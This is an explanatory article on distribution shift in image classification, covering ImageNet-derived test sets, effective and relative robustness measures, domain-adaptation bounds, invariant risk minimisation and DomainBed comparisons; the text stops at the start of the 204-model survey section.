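# Training on a wider range of distributions: effects on robustness, trade-offs between kinds of shift, and comparison with human vision

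## What distribution shift is and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as "strawberry" or "lighthouse". Developers train a neural network to do this by giving it a large collection of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The network then usually does well on new pictures of the same kind, but often much worse on pictures of another kind. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) measured this difference with ResNet-50, a 2015 network design that many researchers still use for comparison. The network was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs from 200 of those classes, but 63.9% of paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other depictions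 of the same 200 classes. People, by contrast, recognise a line drawing about as quickly and accurately as a photograph.

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of images. One question is whether this makes a model more robust to kinds of images it still hasn't seen. Another is whether becoming more robust to one change makes it less robust to another, for example whether a network that learns to handle noise gets worse at handling blur. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can alter images in a controlled way and count the errors. The same questions apply to hospital scans, driving, robots and language models.

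### Distributions and the ways they shift

Researchers describe the source of their examples as a probability distribution, P(X, Y), where X is the input, here a picture, and Y is its label. The distribution determines which pictures occur, how often, and with which labels. A classifier's true error is the probability that it gets the label wrong on an example from that distribution. Nobody can compute this directly, so researchers estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test pictures, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point either way. But the estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the test set. A distribution shift occurs when the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. Test data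 are called in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which pictures appear and how often, and P(Y | X) describes how a picture relates to its label. Going from photographs to sketches changes P(X) a great deal but not P(Y | X), since a sketch of a strawberry is still labeled "strawberry". Statisticians call this covariate shift. P(Y | X) can also change. If two hospitals disagree about when a shadow on a lung scan counts as disease, the same scan can get a different label at each, and a model trained only on the first hospital's scans would not learn the second's convention, however varied those scans were. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, cite a known theoretical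 result that the problem of doing well on the test distribution has no general solution without some assumption about how it relates to the training distribution.

The two kinds of change are harder to separate than the formula suggests because of spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. Wang and colleagues give the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 training pictures with sea in the background show sea turtles. A model that has learned only "sea means sea turtle" labels 95 of them correctly, but it would label only 50 of every 100 correctly in a test collection where half of the pictures with sea in them show tortoises. The relation between the whole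 picture and the label has not changed, since a tortoise in the water is still a tortoise, but the probability of "sea turtle" given a sea background has dropped from 0.95 to 0.5. A change in the inputs can therefore act as a change in their relation to the label for a model that relies on the wrong part of the picture. This is also the main intuition for why wider training data might help, since the background stops being a useful shortcut when the training set contains enough pictures of tortoises in water.

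### Ways of widening the training data

"More diverse data" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A developer can collect more examples of the same kind. ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, has about 14 million labelled pictures in some 21,000 classes, roughly ten times the usual training set. Its pictures are not much more varied in style, because ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes, which reduced its error on non-photographic depictions only slightly, from 63.9% to 62.8%.

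A developer can instead add domains, which are recognisable kinds of data within a larger collection, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. The cleanest test trains a model on several domains and tests it on one that was held out. PACS, a small collection built for this purpose, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Wang and colleagues list results for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, whose accuracy is 87.7% when photographs are held out and 54% when sketches are. Domains are not held out this cleanly from very large web collections. One network in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues was pre-trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and Instagram contains many drawings and paintings. Such a network may score well on drawings only because it was trained on drawings. This problem, called domain contamination, is common in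 models trained on web data.

The remaining option is data augmentation, which means altering the pictures one already has. Practitioners add noise, repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork, or chain together simple operations such as shifting the image and reducing its colours, as AugMix does. DeepAugment, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, passes each photograph through a second network whose workings it randomly disturbs, so that the picture comes out distorted but still recognisable. Adversarial training is also a form of augmentation. It computes a small perturbation to each training picture that makes the model err, and trains on the result. On non-photographic depictions, the style-transfer method brought ResNet-50's error down to 58.5%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and DeepAugment together with AugMix to 53.2%. In this one comparison, distorting the same photographs reduced error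 more than collecting ten times as many. But in another experiment, the same researchers trained on shopfronts from the United States, Mexico and Canada and tested on shopfronts from France. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentations made much difference.

### The test sets

Most of the studies use ImageNet as the training distribution and one or more of seven other sets as the shifted one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sorts such sets into natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images. A drawing on paper therefore counts as natural. The scores quoted below come from networks of 2020 or earlier, so they show how hard each set was when it appeared, not how well the best current models perform.

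ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions, but accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%. Ruling out the two other possible causes points to a difference between the two distributions. The drop is too large to be chance, given the margin of error. It also doesn't seem to come from researchers tuning their models to the old test set over a decade, because later models would then have gained little on the new pictures. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The size of the difference is disputed. A later reanalysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, corrects for statistical biases in how the new set was created and puts the drop at only 3.6%.

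To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. For example, a chair may lie on its side on a bed. Networks trained on ImageNet performed 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. Barbu and colleagues also put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that anyone can check whether ObjectNet images have leaked into a training set.

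ImageNet-A instead contains pictures chosen for being hard. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs, removed those that ResNet-50 models labelled correctly, and chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 ended up in the set. The set's difficulty therefore partly reflects ResNet-50's particular weaknesses, but other networks also failed on the pictures. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right.

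ImageNet-R contains the renditions from the opening example, which are drawings, paintings, sculptures and other non-photographic depictions. They were found using search terms such as "origami" and "tattoo". Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-Sketch, which contains only sketch-like images and matches ImageNet's test set in classes and scale.

The last two sets are synthetic. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 distortions, which they call "corruptions", to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths each. The distortions include Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them because the set is meant to measure how well a model handles new distortions. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos,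 Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made Stylized ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, leaving the large shapes mostly intact. An ordinary ResNet-50 includes the right label in its top five predictions for 92.9% of normal ImageNet pictures and 16.4% of the stylised ones.

| Test set | Size | What changes from ImageNet | Kind of shift |
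|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 photographs, 1,000 classes | Nothing; the usual in-distribution test | None |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 photographs, 1,000 classes | New photographs from a repeat of the same process | Natural |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs, 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs, 200 classes | Only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | Natural, filtered against one model |
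| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Renditions in place of photographs | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About the size of ImageNet's test set, 1,000 classes | Sketches in place of photographs | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet's test photographs in 75 altered versions | Noise, blur, weather and digital distortions | Synthetic |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet's own pictures, altered | Texture replaced by a painting's style | Synthetic |

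### The models

AlexNet and the ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each layer works on the output of the one before. In the common account, early layers respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers can recognize a car. Geirhos and colleagues dispute part of this account because they found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape.

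A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all the patches, using weights that the network computes from the image, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer on.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a training method that can use either kind of network. It trains a picture network and a text network together on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lighthouse" and choosing the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

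### Effective and relative robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is accuracy on the shifted test set. But a better classifier tends to do better on everything, so a high score may reflect general quality rather than any special robustness. Another measure is the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but this can also shrink because the model got worse at ordinary pictures. In the rendition experiment, adversarial training narrowed ResNet-50's gap from 56.0 points to 43.5, while its error rose on both photographs (7.9% to 25.1%) and renditions (63.9% to 68.6%). *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) similarly warns that when a program that generates images or text has a poor score, a small change in that score is not a sign of reliability.

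Whether networks appear to have become more robust can depend on the measure used. Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on ImageNet-C by summing its errors over the five strengths of a distortion and dividing by AlexNet's total. ResNet-50 averages 76.7 on this scale, compared with 100 for AlexNet, which suggests solid progress. They also compute a version that first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, and by that measure there was almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets.

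Taori and colleagues, who surveyed 204 ImageNet models, make the problem concrete with two hypothetical models. Model *a* scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one. Model *b* scores 0.90 and 0.76. Model *b* is ahead on the shifted set by a hair, yet it lost 14 points to the shift where *a* lost 5. Their solution is to ask how well a model does on the shifted set compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They call this effective robustness:

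ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the expected shifted accuracy for a given standard accuracy. β comes from fitting a line to shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, using only standard models (networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set, with no special technique for robustness).

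They fit the line on logit-scaled accuracies. The logit of an accuracy x is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(x / (1 − x)), and the baseline is the x-to-β rule for which

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

with w and b taken from the fit. The scaling stretches the two ends, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best linear fits in practice. It also avoids some nonsense. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to unscaled accuracies for ImageNetV2 (1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points) predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) does the same job with the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which has a very similar shape.

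Taori and colleagues give no baseline for their two models, so this example uses an invented one with w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which means that the shift is expected to halve the odds of a correct answer. Model *a* has an accuracy of 0.80 before the shift, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds gives 2 to 1, an expected accuracy of 0.667. It scores 0.75, so ρ(a) = 0.75 − 0.667 = +0.083. Model *b* has an accuracy of 0.90 before the shift, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the odds gives 4.5 to 1, an expected accuracy of 0.818. It scores 0.76, so ρ(b) = 0.76 − 0.818 = −0.058. Model *a* is more robust by about 14 percentage points, though it gets slightly fewer of the shifted pictures right.

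Now suppose that *a* is what became of *b* after somebody applied a new training technique meant to make it robust. Effective robustness went up by 14 points, and the model got worse on both test sets, from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.76 to 0.75. Nobody would want this technique. It "worked" only because the baseline fell faster than the shifted accuracy did. For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ after an intervention with the same model f before it:

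τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the example, τ = 0.75 − 0.76 = −0.01. (The ImageNet-C score that subtracts clean error also has "relative" in its name, but it is a different measure.) For an intervention to be useful, both numbers must be positive.

This happens with real networks. In Taori and colleagues' model list, a ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized ImageNet scores 60.18% on the standard test, compared with 76.13% for one trained on the normal pictures, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is higher, at +1.4 points rather than −0.77. On Recht and colleagues' linear fit, a 16-point drop on the standard test corresponds to a drop of nearly 18 points on ImageNetV2, so the two-point gain in effective robustness offsets only a small part of the loss.

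A barely positive ρ is also weak evidence of robustness, because the standard models scatter around the line. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore counts an intervention as significant only if it is at least one standard deviation above the line on the logit scale and has τ above zero. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise describes the ideal model as having both high effective robustness and high accuracy on the shifted data.

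ρ depends on the baseline, which is least reliable in cases where one would like to rely on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The ImageNet test set is not in-distribution for the second group, so a model can sit above the ImageNet line because of where its training data came from. This problem affects any comparison of models with different training data. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), with nearly 1,000 models, reports that at very high accuracy, networks trained on plain class labels do better on shifted data than the logit line predicts. A single line also doesn't fit ImageNet-A, because models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score near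 zero, while accuracy climbs steeply among stronger models. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit that baseline in two pieces.

Outside image classification, robustness is often measured against another model rather than a fitted line. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting where moving objects will go), divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error, so a ratio above 1 means the tested model has the lower error. One of its references is the same model trained with no shift between the training and test data.

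Many papers also average accuracy over several shifted test sets before computing robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), for example, defines effective robustness on the mean accuracy over a group of ImageNet shifts. Averaging makes models easier to rank but can hide trade-offs, because a gain on one shift can cancel a loss on another. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the network trained on stylised pictures beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion they tried, but did worse on blur.

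## What theory says about training on several distributions

### Mixtures of the training distributions

Suppose a developer trains a model on photographs, cartoons and sketches and then measures its true error on each: 5% on photographs, 10% on cartoons and 20% on sketches (the numbers are invented). On a test collection that is half photographs and half sketches, the model's error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. Other proportions give other figures, but none above 20%, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest member. In general, if a test distribution Q is a mixture of the training distributions P₁ to P_K in shares q₁ to q_K, then for any fixed model h

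ε_Q(h) = q₁ε₁(h) + … + q_K ε_K(h) ≤ the largest of ε₁(h), …, ε_K(h)

where ε_k(h) is the model's error on P_k.

This guarantee holds for any kind of data and any kind of model, but it requires the true error on each domain. A low average error over the pooled training data is a weaker condition. If sketches make up 1% of the pool, for example, a model can mislabel every sketch and still average 1% error. The guarantee also doesn't cover sketches that follow a different labelling convention, because they count as a new distribution.

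A model's errors on the distributions in the training mixture do not limit its error on a test distribution outside the mixture. For example, a model trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches may get all the mosaics in a test collection right or all of them wrong, whatever its errors on the three kinds of image it was trained on.

### A bound for other test distributions

Any guarantee for the mosaics needs some measure of how they relate to the training data. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider tasks with two labels and a learner that picks one rule h from a fixed set of rules, for example all the rules that a given network can represent. Writing S for the training distribution and T for the test distribution, they prove that

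ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full theorem has one more term, for the uncertainty in estimating d from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The source error ε_S(h) is the error on the training distribution. The divergence d(S, T) compares the training and test inputs without using labels. Any two rules in the set disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of test inputs, and half of d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. If two rules agree on every photograph but disagree on 30% of sketches, photographs can't help the learner choose between them, and the choice changes its predictions on 30% of sketches. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the set achieves.

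To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the test distribution, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the training distribution plus ½ d. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the training distribution is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The errors of h* on the two distributions sum to λ, so the test error of h is at most ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ. With a source error of 5%, a half-divergence of 10% and a joint error of 4%, the test error is at most 19%.

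More training domains mainly help by reducing the divergence. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) derives a version of the bound for several training domains, in which one term measures how far the test distribution is from the closest mixture of these domains. Diverse data or strong augmentation shrinks this term, which is zero when the test distribution is itself such a mixture. More domains do not generally lower the source error, and may raise it, because one model has to fit more kinds of data. They lower the joint error, λ, only if their labels follow the same convention as the test distribution's. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a smaller divergence isn't enough when no rule does well on both the training and test distributions. A more flexible network can lower λ because it can represent more rules, but the extra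 rules may increase the divergence and cannot reduce it.

For large shifts the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The divergence is near zero if the classifier does no better than chance, and reaches its maximum of 2 if it separates them perfectly. Half of that maximum adds 100 percentage points to the bound, which then no longer rules out any error rate. Losing this guarantee doesn't mean a model will probably fail. Modern networks easily separate photographs from sketches, yet even AlexNet classified 54% of the held-out PACS sketches correctly.

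### Training on a uniform distribution

A developer who knows nothing about the test distribution might want to prepare for the worst one. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, ask which training distribution is best for this. They fix a range of possible inputs and consider every test distribution on that range that is sufficiently spread out, as measured by entropy. A parameter γ sets how far the entropy may fall below that of the uniform distribution, which weights every part of the range equally. For instance, γ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 allows a test distribution that covers half of the range evenly and leaves out the rest. The goal is to minimize the model's error on the worst distribution allowed.

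They prove that training on the uniform distribution is optimal for every γ, comparing learners that reach the same average error, below one half, on their own training distributions. A model can have a low average error and still be wrong often in a region with little training data. Suppose 90% of the training data fall in the left half of the range and 10% in the right, and the model errs 5% of the time on that distribution. If all of those errors are in the right half, the model is wrong there half of the time. With uniform training data, a 5% error concentrated in the right half would make the model wrong there only 10% of the time.

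The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal average error. Reaching 5% error is usually harder on a broad distribution than on a narrow one, at least with a fixed number of examples, and Loukas and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't account for finite samples or the built-in biases of particular networks. The theorem also assumes that one correct labelling covers the whole range and that test inputs stay within it. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows. If the model errs on 1% of the range, a γ of about 4.6 allows the test distribution to concentrate entirely on that 1%, so the model could get every test input wrong.

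Nobody can sample photographs uniformly from everything a camera might see, so Loukas and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by giving more weight to training examples from sparsely covered regions. In a small artificial task, this reduced worst-case error at every training-set size they tried, so more data of the same kind did not make up for uneven coverage. Results on real images were mixed. On iWildCam, a collection of animal pictures from automatic cameras, the best of four versions of the method raised macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, from 31.0 to 35.5 on unseen cameras. On PovertyMap, which tests predictions in unseen countries, the best version only matched ordinary training overall. The method needs a good estimate of how densely the training data cover each region, and on some datasets the estimate was too poor to help.

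### How one shift trades off against another

Both results so far concern worst cases. A small example shows how getting better at one shift can make a model worse at another. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The model sees two cues, x₁ and x₂, each equal to y plus independent normal noise of variance 1. One might think of them as an object's outline and its texture. A linear rule adds the cues with weights w₁ and w₂ and answers +1 if the sum is positive. If the noise variances are v₁ and v₂, its error is

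Φ( −(w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The best weight for each cue is its average strength divided by its variance, a special case of a formula that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use. Here both cues are equally good, so the best rule weights them equally and errs Φ(−2/√2) = 7.9% of the time.

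Now let shift A raise the variance of the second cue to 9, and let shift B do the same to the first cue.

| Rule | No shift | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.9% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Weights (1, 1/9), from training on A | 13.5% | 14.6% | 35.6% |
| Weights (1/9, 1), from training on B | 13.5% | 35.6% | 14.6% |
| A rule that recognises the shift and switches weights | 7.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% |

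Training on A makes the rule rely on the first cue. Its error falls from 26.4% to 14.6% on A but rises from 26.4% to 35.6% on B, because B spoils that cue.

Training a linear rule on A and B together gives the same result as training it on unshifted data. The weights come out equal, and the error is 26.4% on both shifts. This happens because swapping the two weights leaves the total loss on A and B unchanged, and with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss that classifiers commonly use, the average of two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. Minimizing the number of mistakes instead would give different weights, since the weights (1, 1/9) have an average error of 25.1% over the two shifts. But that rule is wrong 35.6% of the time on B, and no linear rule gets below 26.4% on both shifts.

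A more capable model can avoid the trade-off if the input shows which cue is noisy, as visible grain does in a picture. It can then use the weights for A on pictures from A and the weights for B on pictures from B, with an error rate of 14.6% on both. Whether wider training data lead to a compromise or an improvement on every shift therefore depends on the model's capacity as well as the data. Networks trained on noise and blur may face a similar trade-off between fine detail and coarse shape.

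Work on combining several models makes the idea of switching precise. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) starts with one model per training domain and averages their predictions, giving each model more weight on inputs that its domain was more likely to produce. If every model has a loss of at most ε on its own domain, some choice of weights keeps the combined loss arbitrarily close to ε on any mixture of the domains, even if the proportions are unknown. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) provides guarantees for domains whose labelling probabilities differ. These methods depend on how likely each domain is to produce a given input, which is hard to estimate for photographs.

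The benefit of switching does not necessarily carry over to a new shift. If shift C raises both variances to 9, equal weights are best, with an error rate of 31.9%. A model that mistakes C for A and applies the weights (1, 1/9) has an error rate of 35.6%, so it does worse than the simple rule on C despite doing better on both A and B. But smaller departures from the training mixture can be harmless. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) tested the combination method on reviews of four kinds of product. Each of two training distributions contained three of the kinds, and the test distribution contained all four in equal parts, which no mixture of the two can match exactly. The combined model still did better than the individual ones.

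### Domains that disagree about the label

Increasing a model's capacity does not help when two domains give the same input different labels and nothing in the input identifies the domain. Suppose the two hospitals in the earlier lung-scan example receive the same kinds of scan but label 10% of them differently. Any answer on a disputed scan is wrong at one of the hospitals, so the model's two error rates add up to at least 10%, whether it splits the errors evenly or follows one hospital throughout. λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is therefore also at least 10%. More scans from the same two hospitals would give a more exact estimate of the disagreement but would not reduce it. A model that also receives the hospital's name can follow each hospital's convention, but it cannot determine which convention a third hospital uses.

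How often this happens depends on the kind of data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tables of census and traffic records, where a model predicts, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points from one to the other. Changes in P(Y | X) explained more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs by their detailed count, though their introduction gives 80%. They suspect the cause is missing information. For example, a census record doesn't describe the local economy, so the same job and education can go with different incomes in California and Puerto Rico.

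Their results also limit how well effective robustness applies beyond images. When they simulated a change in P(X) alone, by shifting the age of Californians in the sample, accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after it. It explained 19% when the shift was from California to Puerto Rico, so a fitted line would be of little use for judging how robust any single model is. In such cases they recommend collecting data from the new place or recording the missing variable over changing the algorithm. They expect strong changes of this kind to be rarer in image recognition, because annotators normally label a picture from what it shows.

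### Invariant risk minimisation

Spurious correlations are an intermediate case between stable labels and outright conflict, and here separate training domains provide information that a single pool does not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show green pasture, and in another 90%. A developer who keeps the two collections separate can see that the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Shuffling all the pictures together discards this information, and a model trained on the pool may still rely on the background.

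Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training method. It seeks features of the input for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Formally, it chooses features Φ and a classifier w to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being optimal on Φ in every training domain e

where Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. Solving this exactly is hard, so the practical version fixes the classifier and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures, in each domain, how steeply the loss would change if one scaled the model's output slightly up or down. A steep change means that the domain would prefer a different classifier.

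An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how IRM can lose accuracy within the training domains. A cause X₁ with variance s produces an outcome Y, which equals X₁ plus noise of variance s. Y then produces an effect X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both has weight 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂. In a domain with s = 10 these weights are 0.09 and 0.91; with s = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. The best weight for predicting from X₁ alone is 1 in both domains, so IRM should keep X₁ and discard X₂. At s = 10 this raises the mean squared error from about 0.9 to 10. But the prediction is unaffected if something interferes with X₂ in a test domain, whereas the ordinary prediction could be wrong by any amount.

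Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the largest error over the training domains amounts to minimising a weighted average of the domain errors. Such training therefore protects against new mixtures of the domains, whereas IRM is meant to work beyond those mixtures. They prove that IRM does so for linear models, given enough sufficiently different domains. For an input of d numbers and a representation of rank r, the proof requires d − r + d/r domains, which is 100 when d is 100 and r is 10. They regard this number as pessimistic and report that two domains often sufficed in their experiments.

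Rosenfeld and colleagues gave a more precise count of the domains needed, using a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d_e others have a relation that varies by domain. With linear models, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more than d_e training domains. Otherwise it can combine unreliable features into one that looks reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two background cues average 3y and 1y in one domain and 1y and 3y in another, where y is the label and the noise is the same throughout. Their sum averages 4y in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM uses it because it gives a lower training loss than the stable features alone. In a third domain where both cues averaged 1y, the sum would average 2y and no longer satisfy the constraint. Photographs may have thousands of such features, and few datasets have more than a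 handful of domains.

The result is worse for non-linear models, which include all deep networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that does not use the varying features on nearly all the training data, and so incurs almost no penalty, but uses them as an ordinarily trained model would once the test domain is far enough from the training domains. If the correlation reverses there, its accuracy can fall close to zero. The construction proves that such a solution exists, not that training will always find it. Ruling it out requires training domains that roughly cover the space of possible domains, and then ordinary training would do about as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that even in a simple task with two binary inputs, where two domains contain enough information to identify the stable relation, the practical version of IRM can miss it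 because its penalty tests a weaker condition than the original definition.

### Ordinary training compared with special algorithms

IRM is one of many algorithms for learning from several domains. Others make the features of different domains statistically alike, or give more weight to the domain with the largest error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimisation. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, including PACS, and tests each model on a domain held out of training. The study used the same networks, augmentations and number of hyperparameter trials for every algorithm. The whole study ran three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

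The outcome depended more on how they chose the settings than on the algorithm. They tried choosing settings by accuracy on three kinds of data: fresh data from the training domains, a held-out training domain, and the test domain itself. Choosing on the test domain is unfair because it uses data the model is supposed never to have seen, but it indicates how much a better choice of settings could help.

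| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM | Range of the eight special algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5–67.2% |
| One training domain held out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.1–64.7% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.2–69.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average. On PACS, ordinary training scored 85.7%, above the 84.5% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite as the best published result, and it reached 79.1% on held-out sketches. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and add that rival algorithms might improve with the same changes. Every method in the comparison trained on the same domains, so the test does not measure how much the extra domains contributed.

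Colored MNIST, one of the seven collections, shows why the method of choosing settings matters. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for IRM. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the digits deliberately mislabelled, so a model that uses only shape gets 75% right. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Anyone who picks settings by accuracy on the training domains will pick a model that uses colour. With settings chosen that way, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three possible test domains. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore help on the problem it was made for if the developer has some data from the test distribution.

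Later work has tried to explain or overcome these results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes the weak results to the penalties, which may make a model fit its training domains less well and so cancel any gain in stability. It instead minimizes the penalty only among models that fit the training data as well as possible, and reports results that support this explanation. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) compares the full distribution of losses in each domain, whereas earlier methods compared averages. It reports consistent gains over those methods under the DomainBed procedure, but also a decrease on one dataset, which it attributes to overfitting.

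The comparisons Loukas and colleagues list look much like the original ones. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, ordinary training and thirteen special algorithms all scored between 9.8% and 10.5%, about what a model gets by using only colour. On iWildCam's unseen cameras, ordinary training scored 31.0, a method that aligns feature statistics across domains (CORAL) scored 32.8, and IRM scored 15.1.

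## Surveys of existing models trained on different data

DomainBed varied the algorithm rather than the training data. The easiest way to study the effect of the data is to run the same tests on networks that others have already trained, some on ImageNet alone and some on much larger collections.

### The 204-model survey

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which they described as 100 times the scale of earlier work. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The test conditions covered 38 kinds of distortion, stylised pictures, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. Three of the natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four use video frames, and for two of those, a model's answer counts as correct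 only if it also labels the neighbouring frames correctly.

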